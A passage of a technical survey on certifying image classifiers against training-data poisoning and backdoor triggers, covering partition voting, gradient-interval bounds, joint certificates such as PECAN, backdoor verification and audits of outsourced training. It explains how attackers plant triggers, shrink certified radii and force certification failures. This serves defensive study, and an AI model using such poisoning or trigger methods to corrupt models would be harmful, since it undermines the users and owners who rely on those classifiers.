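| Road signs | Run-off, 16 networks per part | 83.67 | 77.84 | 70.63 | 57.97 |

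Rezaei and colleagues also report a much higher figure of 47.61% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20, with 32 networks per part. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because doubling the number of networks per part changed certified accuracy by 20 points in this setting but by less than half a point in every other setting they tested.

Finite aggregation takes longer to train because it uses extra networks. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training took 47.3 hours on one GPU, compared with about 3 hours for plain partitioning.

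All these figures assume the attacker can choose a new set of planted images for each test image, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned dataset against all of them. For a single insertion or deletion, plain partitioning with 50 parts certified 67.85% of CIFAR-10 images individually, while a joint calculation showed that accuracy could not fall below 68.79%. The joint calculation takes too much computation when the attacker can make many changes.

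### If only the labels can be wrong

A certificate can tolerate many more poisoned examples if the owner trusts the images and doubts only the labels. A network can then learn general visual features from all the images without using labels, and each part needs only enough labels to train a simple classifier on those features. Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts this way. The classifiers' vote was 89.02% accurate, twice the accuracy of the ordinary method with as many parts, and half of the test images were certified against 392 flipped labels. On road signs, with 400 parts, the accuracy was 95.80% and half of the test images were certified against 176 flipped labels. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can insert or alter images, since one planted image could affect the features that every classifier uses.

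These certificates still assume that a single wrong label can change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label flips it takes to change each network's vote, then find the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's decision. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2 for "stop" and ties favour "stop". An attacker must switch four networks to change the result, so the ordinary certificate covers three flips. But if switching any one of the eight takes at least 12 flips, switching four takes at least 48, so the new certificate covers 47.

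Finding the combination that requires the fewest flips takes polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, this certificate with ten parts covered up to 26.5% more flips for the median image than the ordinary certificate did with 1,000 parts, so owners may not need thousands of networks. However, the exact flip counts are for infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. For a network of finite width, the owner needs another way to bound the number of flips.

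### Bounding a whole training run

The second approach keeps one network and follows its parameters through training. A training step changes each parameter from $\theta$ to $\theta - \lambda g$, where $g$ is the average gradient over a batch of images and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, keep an interval $[L, U]$ around every parameter that contains every value an attacker within the budget could produce. Before training, each interval is a single number. At each step, interval bounds like those used to verify networks give a range $[g_L, g_U]$ for the average gradient, and the new interval is

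$$[\,L - \lambda g_U,\;\; U - \lambda g_L\,]$$

After training, the owner runs a test image through the network with intervals in place of parameters and compares the resulting score ranges, as in a proof of local robustness.

A planted image could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the owner must clip each entry of every image's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. In a batch of $b$ images, $k$ planted ones can then contribute at most $k\kappa/b$, positive or negative, to each entry of the average gradient.

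The intervals can become far too wide because they never narrow. Each step adds $\lambda(g_U - g_L)$ to the width, even if real training would bring the possible values closer together. In a simple example, a single parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and its gradient on every clean image is $\theta$ itself. Ten images in each batch of 1,000 are planted, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$. Every real training step pulls $\theta$ back towards 0, so the attacker can never move it further than about 0.01. To calculate the upper end of the interval, however, the method combines the highest $\theta$ with the gradient for the lowest, which is negative and so pushes the upper end up. Each step multiplies the distance from 0 to either end by 1.099 and adds 0.001. After 40 steps, the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.43, which is over 40 times too wide.

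Two further simplifications widen the intervals. The calculation uses the worst $k$ images for each parameter separately, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all parameters. It also allows $k$ poisoned images in every batch instead of $k$ in the whole dataset. Useful guarantees therefore often required large batches or few passes through the data. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

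On handwritten digits, Abstract Gradient Training produced certificates against flipped labels in seconds, while partition aggregation with 3,000 networks took about 20 hours. But partition aggregation certified more images in every setting tested. Abstract Gradient Training did better on the two-class task of distinguishing normal from abnormal retinal scans, where only the last layer was trained on the suspect data. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 showing a newly added disease. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 of those 3,000 before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network without the new data.

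The guarantee also depends on fixed initial weights, image order and training settings. Partition aggregation fixes its random seeds too, but its proof assumes the worst possible vote from any network whose training data changed, regardless of how the change affects training.

### Exact certification and its limits

Tighter bounds take much more computation. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compared several methods on a model with ten parameters and an artificial dataset of 128 points, with one flipped label. One method produced intervals with a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. Linear programming reduced the width to 207.7 in 157 seconds. An exact formulation reduced it to 15.3 in 54 minutes, and trying every possible label flip confirmed that no interval could be narrower.

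Sosnin and colleagues' exact method (2026) encodes the planted data, every training step and the final predictions in one mixed-integer program. The parameters are variables in this program, so multiplying them by the planted data gives quadratic terms, which are harder to handle than the linear constraints for a trained network. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver's bound on the strongest possible attack is a certificate. The certificate is exact when the strongest attack found matches this bound, and it is still valid if the solver runs out of time first.

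| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 | One linear layer |
| Halfmoons (artificial) | 100 | 2, expanded to 9 | One linear layer |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | One linear layer |

Given an hour per problem, the solver proved its answers optimal on Halfmoons only when fewer than six labels were flipped. The interval-based methods certified 0% accuracy on all three datasets, so the exact method is an improvement at this size. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, and a useful image classifier has many layers.

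#### Why label poisoning is hard to certify exactly

Exact certification can be computationally hard even for linear classifiers. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the labels, including the flipped ones, and gives one test example the attacker's label. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete. For one handwritten 0, flipping two labels out of thousands was enough for some such classifier to label it a 4.

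The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, the problem of finding a small set of points in a graph that touches every line. Each point $i$ becomes a negative training example in which feature $i$ is 1 and the rest are 0. Each line between points $i$ and $j$ becomes a positive example in which features $i$, $j$ and one extra feature are 1. The attacker wants a negative label for the test example, in which only the extra feature is 1.

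Suppose first that the classifier adds up weights with no constant term. The attacker needs a negative weight $w_0$ on the extra feature. The example for a line stays positive only if $w_i + w_j + w_0 \ge 0$, so $w_i$ or $w_j$ must be positive, and the attacker must flip the label of the point with the positive weight. The flipped points therefore touch every line. Flipping a line's label instead never reduces the number of flips, since flipping one of its end points also works. The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the points in the smallest vertex cover.

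The published proof also allows a constant term, but it has a gap in that case. A classifier with every weight at 5 and a constant of −10 fits all the labels and gives the attacker's answer without any flips. Adding enough positive examples whose features are all 0 repairs the proof, because they prevent the constant from being negative.

This theorem is compatible with Mohgaonkar and colleagues' polynomial-time certificates because those apply to one known training procedure, whereas Gupta and colleagues count an attack as successful if any suitable linear classifier exists, even if training would not find it. For larger datasets, they compute a lower limit by solving the problem exactly on small parts and adding the results. The sum is valid because a classifier that fits the whole dataset also fits every part.

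### Random training sets and differential privacy

Randomized smoothing can also be applied to training data by training many networks on randomly changed datasets and taking a vote. One version trains each network on a random sample. If each network trains on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and ten of the 50,000 are planted, about 82% of the networks train on no planted image. The other 18% is close to the 20% of votes that ten planted images can affect when the dataset is split into 50 separate parts. However, the owner can train only a limited number of networks and has to estimate the vote, which adds a probability of error for every test image. The finite aggregation paper reports that such methods certify less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images for ten planted images and less than 25% for 20, with an error probability of 0.1%. Plain partitioning certified over 46% and about 34%, with no error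 probability.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing method flips training labels at random. For linear classifiers, they could calculate the vote's outcome exactly, so these certificates are deterministic. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 covered 175 flipped labels, less than half of the 392 for partition aggregation with trusted images. Weber and colleagues added noise to the training images instead. Their certificates hold up to a limit on the total change across the dataset. For 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest reported L2 radius was equivalent to changing two pixels completely.

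*Differential privacy* was designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. A randomised training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of outcomes,

$$P(M(A) \in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(B) \in S) + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy leakage, not a perturbation radius, and $\delta$ allows for a small probability of failure. With $\delta = 0$, replacing $k$ examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 5% of training runs on the suspect data produce a network that misreads a certain stop sign. Changing 23 examples could raise that share to at most 49.9%, so "stop" remains the most likely answer. This bound applies to the random training procedure, so the particular network the owner trained could still misread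 the sign.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

Most known attacks use more planted images than these certificates cover. Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 backdoors used more than 150 planted images, and most tests of detectors on that dataset used at least 500. A certificate for 150 insertions would need at least 300 networks even if they all predicted the same class, and twice as many if the attacker altered existing images instead. For a budget of 20, the best method in the table above certifies only 27% of CIFAR-10 test images.

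Some attacks need much less poisoned data: *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) cites backdoors that worked with 0.01% of the data corrupted. In CIFAR-10 that would be five images, and the methods in the table certify about 60% of test images against five insertions. But certificates depend on the number of planted images, not their share of the data, so a certificate for five images would not cover 0.01% of a million-image dataset, which is 100 images.

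Larger datasets should help the defender. If each part keeps 1,000 images, ten times as much data gives ten times as many networks and roughly ten times the certified budget. By Manoj and Blum's theorem, the attacker may need no more images than before. But each network would still be only as accurate as one trained on 1,000 images.

A vote can also withstand attacks much larger than its certificate covers. The proof assumes that one planted image is enough to control a network's vote, but when 150 images are spread over 50 parts, each network trains on only about three, which may be too few to teach it a trigger. The 2026 language-model paper measured this effect for text, where splitting the data and combining the models' answers reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. An attacker who knows about the vote could still design the planted examples to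 work in smaller numbers.

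## Combining robustness proofs with dataset screening

A poisoning certificate covers changes to the training data, but only for an unchanged test image. A backdoor attacker changes the training data and the test image, so a guarantee against backdoors has to cover both changes at once.

### What each method leaves open

A verifier takes the network's weights as given, so it can correctly certify clean stop signs at 8/255 while the yellow-square backdoor still works, because the backdoor's trigger lies outside that radius. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that a certificate rules out triggers that are small changes when measured in the certificate's norm. Such a certificate does not rule out physical triggers or semantic ones, which are ordinary features of a scene that the attacker has linked to a label.

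Conversely, screening the training data does not guarantee robustness. A network trained on perfectly clean images can still misread a sign when the image's pixels change by a few colour levels.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, measured the effect of relying on one kind of defence. They planted a BadNets backdoor, with triggers of 8 by 8 pixels, in 20 of the 10,000 training images of a two-class version of CIFAR-10. PatchGuard++ is a certified defence against patches added to images when the classifier is in use, and PECAN is their own combination of partition voting with robustness proofs.

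| Defence | Triggered images: attack succeeds | Triggered images: correct answer | Triggered images: no certified answer | Clean images: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 4.5 | – | 89.7 |
| Partition voting | 6.2 | 24.6 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| PatchGuard++ | 1.6 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 77.2 |
| PECAN | 0.9 | 22.9 | about 77 | 69.6 |

PatchGuard++ stopped the attack only by giving no answer for almost every triggered image. On a malware dataset with 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 67% of the time both with no defence and after screening with spectral signatures. Partition voting reduced the success rate to 34%, robustness proofs alone to 7% and PECAN to 2%, though PECAN gave no certified answer for 68% of the malware.

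### Poison aimed at the certificates

An attacker can also poison the data to make a classifier less provably robust. Mehra and others did this to classifiers certified with randomized smoothing in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020). Their attack slightly changes training images but leaves the labels correct. It uses optimisation to find changes that reduce the certified radii of the network trained on those images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius for ships fell from 0.521 to 0.059.

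This attack did not make any certificate false. But an owner who sees small radii for one class cannot easily tell whether the class was attacked or is just hard to classify.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies triggers that make certification fail. If a car hands control to the driver whenever it can't certify its classification of a sign, an attacker with such a trigger can force handovers at will. Switching off the least active neurons, an existing defense against backdoors, helped only partly. With 75% of neurons switched off, a digit classifier classified 63.6% of triggered images correctly and was certifiably robust on 38.0%, at a radius of 0.02.

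### When separate guarantees compose

Suppose an attacker plants 250 images and a filter misses 10 of them. The owner trains 250 networks on separate parts of the screened data, and a certificate guarantees that their vote on a stop sign would not change if up to 40 training images were inserted or deleted. Whether that certificate covers the attack depends on how the filter decides which images to remove.

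#### A rule fixed in advance

The easy case is a filter that judges each image by a fixed rule, such as a threshold on the output of a network trained only on trusted images. Planting one image then has no effect on whether the filter keeps another. If $C$ is the clean dataset, $P$ the planted images and $h$ the filter,

$$h(C \cup P) = h(C) \cup h(P)$$

Here $h(P)$ contains 10 images, so the training data are within 10 changes of $h(C)$ and the certificate for 40 changes holds. It guarantees that the classifier predicts the same label as it would if the owner had screened and trained on clean data. Clean images that the filter wrongly discards are missing from both datasets, so false alarms reduce accuracy but don't count toward the 40 changes.

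With the filter, a guarantee against 40 planted images can cover an attack with 250, but only if the filter misses at most 40 of them. A measured detection rate doesn't guarantee this against an attacker who knows the filter's rule. If the filter fails completely, the owner still has the original guarantee against 40 planted images.

#### A filter fitted to the suspect data

Most detectors, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and the RPP detector by Lin and colleagues, use a network trained on the whole suspect dataset, so each image's score depends on all the others.

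A single planted image can then make the filter discard many clean images. Suppose each image has one feature, and the filter discards any image whose feature is more than 1 away from the class average. If a class has 100 images at −1 and 100 at 1, the average is 0 and the filter keeps them all. Planting one image at 1 moves the average to about 0.005, so the filter discards all 100 images at −1. The training data have now changed by one insertion and 100 deletions, far more than the 40 changes the certificate covers.

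Screening the images after partitioning them, instead of before, restores the number of planted images the proof can tolerate. The owner first assigns images to parts with the hash function, then screens each part using only its own images, as the first stage of training that part's network. The proof for partition voting already allows for any change in the vote of a network whose data changed, so one planted image still controls at most one vote. The filter must be repeatable, as training must be, and the attacker must not be able to alter anything the parts share, such as trusted images or a pretrained network.

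The drawback is that a small part gives detectors few images to analyze. If CIFAR-10 is split into 50 parts, each has about 100 images per class, and 250 planted images add up to only about five per part. The certificate doesn't rely on the filter in this arrangement, so screening helps only if it improves the training data enough that more networks vote for the right label.

#### Changes to the data and the image

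Write $D$ for the owner's possibly poisoned dataset and $F_D$ for the classifier trained on it. For a test image $x$ that the owner knows to be clean, a poisoning certificate and a robustness proof do add up. The certificate gives $F_D(x) = F_C(x)$, and the proof gives $F_D(x') = F_D(x)$ for every $x'$ within the perturbation radius, so

$$F_D(x') = F_D(x) = F_C(x)$$

On the road, however, the camera captures only $x'$, which may already contain a trigger. The owner can compute the same two guarantees around $x'$. The first shows that a cleanly trained classifier would give $x'$ the same label as the deployed classifier does, and the second shows that the deployed classifier would also give $x$ that label. Neither shows which label a cleanly trained classifier would give $x$. It could label $x$ "stop" even if both classifiers label $x'$ "speed limit" and the deployed one gives $x$ that label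 too. Ruling this out requires a joint certificate, which covers simultaneous changes to the training data and the image.

#### Adding error probabilities

If one guarantee fails with probability at most $\alpha_1$ and another with probability at most $\alpha_2$, then both hold with probability at least $1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$, whether or not the errors are independent. For example, if a filter has a 1% chance of missing more poisoned images than its limit allows, and the smoothed vote that follows has a 0.1% chance of error, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most 1.1%.

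The sum of the error probabilities becomes a problem when thousands of certificates rely on the same randomly trained networks. If an owner wants 10,000 certificates to all hold with 99.9% confidence, each can have an error probability of at most one in ten million. For 1,000 networks that vote unanimously, this lowers the provable vote share from 0.993, the value for a single certificate at 99.9% confidence, to 0.984.

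Assumptions about the attacker have no known probabilities to add up. A chain of conditional guarantees holds only if every assumption in it is true.

### Joint certificates

PECAN trains one network on each part of the data. For each test image, it tries to prove that each network's label survives every permitted change to the image. A network without a proof counts as one that the trigger might control. Let $N_1$ be the number of proved votes for the winning class, $N_2$ the most proved votes for any rival, and $N_3$ the number of networks without a proof. An attacker with $k$ insertions or deletions can reduce the winner to $N_1 - k$ votes and raise the rival to $N_2 + N_3 + k$, so the budget is

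$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, 140 of 250 networks voted "stop" and 60 voted "speed limit", which gave a budget of 40 with no trigger. If the verifier proves 130 of the "stop" votes, 50 of the "speed limit" votes and 45 of the other 50, then 25 networks have no proof and the budget falls to 27.

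The published formula can overstate the budget because it picks the rival with the most votes, proved or unproved, and then counts only that rival's proved votes. If 30 networks vote "stop" with a proof, 10 vote "speed limit" without one and 9 vote "yield" with one, the published formula gives a budget of 10 when ties favour "stop". But a trigger could move the ten unproved votes to "yield", which would reduce the lead to 11 and the true budget to 5. The formula above avoids this error by choosing the rival with the most proved votes.

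Zhang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee works in reverse, from a poisoned dataset and a triggered image back to the clean ones. It therefore covers the photograph that a car's camera actually takes, which may contain a trigger. The guarantee limits attacks on the certificate too, because each planted image affects only one network and can lower the budget for a clean image by at most one. There seems to be no other defence designed for the kind of attack that Mehra and others introduced.

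PECAN needs a robustness proof for every network, which is slow when the networks are large. Running α,β-CROWN on 100 ResNets to certify one Tiny ImageNet image took 42 minutes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used small fully connected networks and the faster CROWN-IBP bounds, but the certified budgets were still small.

#### Random training sets and noisy images

The same three researchers had earlier built a probabilistic joint certificate in *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022). BagFlip trains 1,000 networks on random samples of the data, with some pixel values randomly changed. It changes the test image in the same way before the networks vote on its label. An argument based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma bounds how far an attacker could shift the vote.

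The table gives certified accuracy in percent when the attacker may alter one pixel value in the test image and one in each poisoned training image.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | No training images poisoned | Some training images poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 91.9 (3% poisoned) |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 71.7 | 41.0 | 29.2 (0.2% poisoned) |

On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the certified budget was almost zero, because the training images tolerate less noise than digits do. PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on both CIFAR-10 and the digits. PECAN's networks can also make any number of predictions, whereas BagFlip users must train new networks after a fixed number to keep the error probability valid.

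#### Splitting the pixels

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the pixels, rather than the images, among the networks. Each network trains on every image but uses only its own few pixels. A trigger that always occupies the same few pixels can influence only the networks that use those pixels, both during training and afterward. The guarantee is deterministic and covers evasion, patches, poisoning and backdoors.

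The method doesn't cover inserted images or changed labels, and image classifiers perform much worse with so little input. In PECAN's test on the two CIFAR-10 classes, each of 256 networks received only four pixels, and the method certified nothing.

#### Intervals from training to prediction

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) combines parameter intervals like those in *Abstract Gradient Training* with intervals for the test image's pixels. Its guarantee holds when an attacker can change every value in every training image and in the test image by up to $\epsilon$. The guarantee is deterministic and applies to a single, normally trained network.

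On the digits 1 and 7, a network trained from scratch reached 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.0001, where guessing would give 50%. That radius is about a fortieth of one colour level. Ordinary image files store only whole-number levels, so an attacker can't make a change that small in them, and the certificate covers no attack on such files. Lorenz and colleagues identify the growing intervals as the main obstacle. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining such bounds with partition voting, but leave that to future work.

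#### Composition through differential privacy

Differential privacy has rules for adding up the effects of several random steps. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies them to random training followed by random noise on the test image. For each privacy leakage $\varepsilon$, let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest failure allowance for which the definition holds, for every attack within the stated limits. If "stop" has probability $p_1$ on the owner's data and its nearest rival $p_2$, then without the attack their probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ would satisfy

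$$q_1 \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big), \qquad 1 - q_2 \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The label is safe if the two right-hand sides add up to more than 1, since "stop" must then beat its rival.

Suppose the training step has $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.01$ for all the planted images together, and the noise step has $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The simplest rule adds the two pairs, giving $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.02$. With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, each right-hand side is 0.564, so the label is safe. The paper's method combines the whole functions $\delta(\varepsilon)$ numerically, which gives larger certificates than adding single pairs.

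An owner can therefore replace the training method or the type of noise and recompute the certificate, as long as the new step's privacy function is known. The paper derives this function for partition voting and for DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, and tests both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished network

The buyer of a trained network can't split its training data into parts. But a backdoor's trigger has to work on many images, so proving that no such trigger exists is easier than proving local robustness to arbitrary patches on each image.

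In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) test whether any single patch of a given size, in one fixed position, could make a network assign at least 90% of images to a chosen class. Their program picks five images at random. For every position, it uses DeepPoly bounds to derive the conditions a patch would have to meet to work on each image. If a solver shows that no patch meets all five sets of conditions at any position, then no patch works on all five images.

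A trigger that worked on 90% of images would work on all five images in a batch about $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time, so at most 41% of batches could be clear, meaning that no trigger works on all five. The program keeps drawing batches until a statistical test decides whether the true share of clear batches is higher than 41%. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, the program ruled out such triggers for the class "0" after 95 batches, the fewest the test allows, and for the class "2" after 188.

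The test wrongly clears a class about 1% of the time. Testing all ten classes doesn't raise the chance of missing a backdoor above that, because a backdoored network passes only if the test errs on the class the attacker chose.

Pham and Sun verified most of their clean digit classifiers and found working triggers for the backdoored ones. They also found fairly effective triggers for some networks that nobody had attacked, so finding a trigger doesn't prove sabotage. The method doesn't cover triggers that vary from image to image, and its published tests use only digits.

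*CBD* (2023) presents a certified detector that needs only a small set of clean images. The detector adds random noise to one image from each class and averages the class probabilities. In a backdoored network, the noise tends to push images of every class towards the attacker's class, which raises that class's average probability. The detector compares the highest average with the highest averages from a few networks trained on clean images, which limits the false-alarm rate.

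CBD guarantees detection if the trigger is small enough and survives noise well enough. For triggers with an L2 size of at most 0.75 and a success rate above 90%, it detected every attack on German road signs and guaranteed detection for 98% of them. On Tiny ImageNet it detected 72% of attacks and guaranteed detection for 40%. These rates are higher than PECAN's certified accuracy, but as PECAN's developers point out, recognising a backdoored network is easier than classifying images correctly despite a backdoor. Attackers can also choose triggers that don't meet CBD's conditions, such as a Post-it note, whose L2 size is far above 0.75. RPP later adapted CBD's idea to individual training images.

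### Checking how somebody trained the network

The certificates for partition voting assume honest training. An owner who hires a trainer can test that assumption by repeating part of the work. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer record checkpoints and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them after each pass over the data. The verifier then picks $k$ short segments at random, reruns them and compares the resulting weights. If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated, the chance of catching at least one is at least

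$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If the trainer fabricates 10% of the segments, 30 checks catch the fraud 96% of the time. Reaching the same detection rate when only 1% are fabricated takes more than 300 checks. These figures hold only if the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will pick.

The method also compares gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own training run. It rejected 0% to 4.4% of honest runs, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the computation of a single training run. The tests used networks with at most 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues state that neither check is a formal proof.

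Rerunning a segment confirms that the trainer followed the recorded procedure on the recorded data. If the data contain planted images, the rerun reproduces the backdoor without detecting it. It would also miss a cryptographic backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers.

### A traffic-sign classifier from data to road

A developer of a road-sign classifier could combine these methods as follows.

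| Step | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a fingerprint of each image when collecting it | Nobody altered or added images afterwards without detection | Honest collection and labelling, safe keys |
| Split the data by hash, then screen each part | Nothing by itself, but the vote's budget survives | A repeatable filter, no shared suspect data |
| Train one network per part with a certified-training loss | Nothing by itself, but more proofs succeed | Honest training |
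| Verify every network and count the votes | No label change from $k$ planted images and an image change within $\epsilon$ | An attack within both limits, a correct verifier, negligible rounding |
| Monitor the deployed classifier | Nothing for a single image | Attacks that show up in the statistics |

Provenance checks can also strengthen the robustness guarantee. Suppose most images come from the developer's own cameras and the rest from an outside supplier. The developer could send all of the supplier's images to 5 of the 50 parts. The supplier then controls at most five votes, however many images it poisons, and any label that leads by more than ten votes is safe. This works because the number of poisoned images matters to the proof only through the number of networks they affect.

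Plain partition voting with 50 parts certifies 74.15% of German road signs against ten insertions or deletions of training images. Requiring robustness to image changes as well can only lower that share, because a sign then counts only if both guarantees hold for it. Certified training is likely to lower it further, since each network learns from only about 18 images per class.

Branch and bound is also too slow to run in a moving car. Before release, the developer can run complete verification on clean test images, where separate proofs about the vote can be combined. On the road, the classifier needs certificates that take a single pass through each network, such as interval bounds. Signs without a certificate need a fallback, and monitoring should include their number, since a sudden rise could mean bad weather or an availability attack. Each retraining on new images requires new certificates.

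### What standards and laws ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most explicit about these attacks. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't require a proof or set a perturbation radius or poisoning budget. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety legislation, so Article 15 affects a car's sign classifier only indirectly, when lawmakers take it into account in the vehicle rules.

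ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the standard that most closely matches the verification step. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks but sets no minimum level of robustness, so a developer can follow it and still report a low certified accuracy.

In its 2024 concept paper, which includes guidance on learning assurance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to justify how they collected and prepared the data, document training, and show that the trained model is stable under small input changes. Formal methods are one way to show this stability. The guidance is for aviation, but a car maker could use the same structure.

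The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes voluntary guidance, including Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks and a general framework for managing AI risks. None of these four sets of rules requires a certificate against a stated number of planted images, let alone a joint certificate.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Such a result can't invalidate the certificates for image classifiers. Gödel's theorems concern systems that can express arithmetic over all whole numbers, where some true statements have no proof. Local robustness of a fixed ReLU network is a much narrower question, which a complete verifier can always settle in finite time. Whether a fixed, repeatable training program withstands poisoning can in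 principle also be settled in finite time, because there are finitely many image files of a given size and finitely many ways to alter $k$ of them.

The case for monitoring a sign classifier has a simpler basis: an attacker can exceed the certified radius or the poisoning budget.
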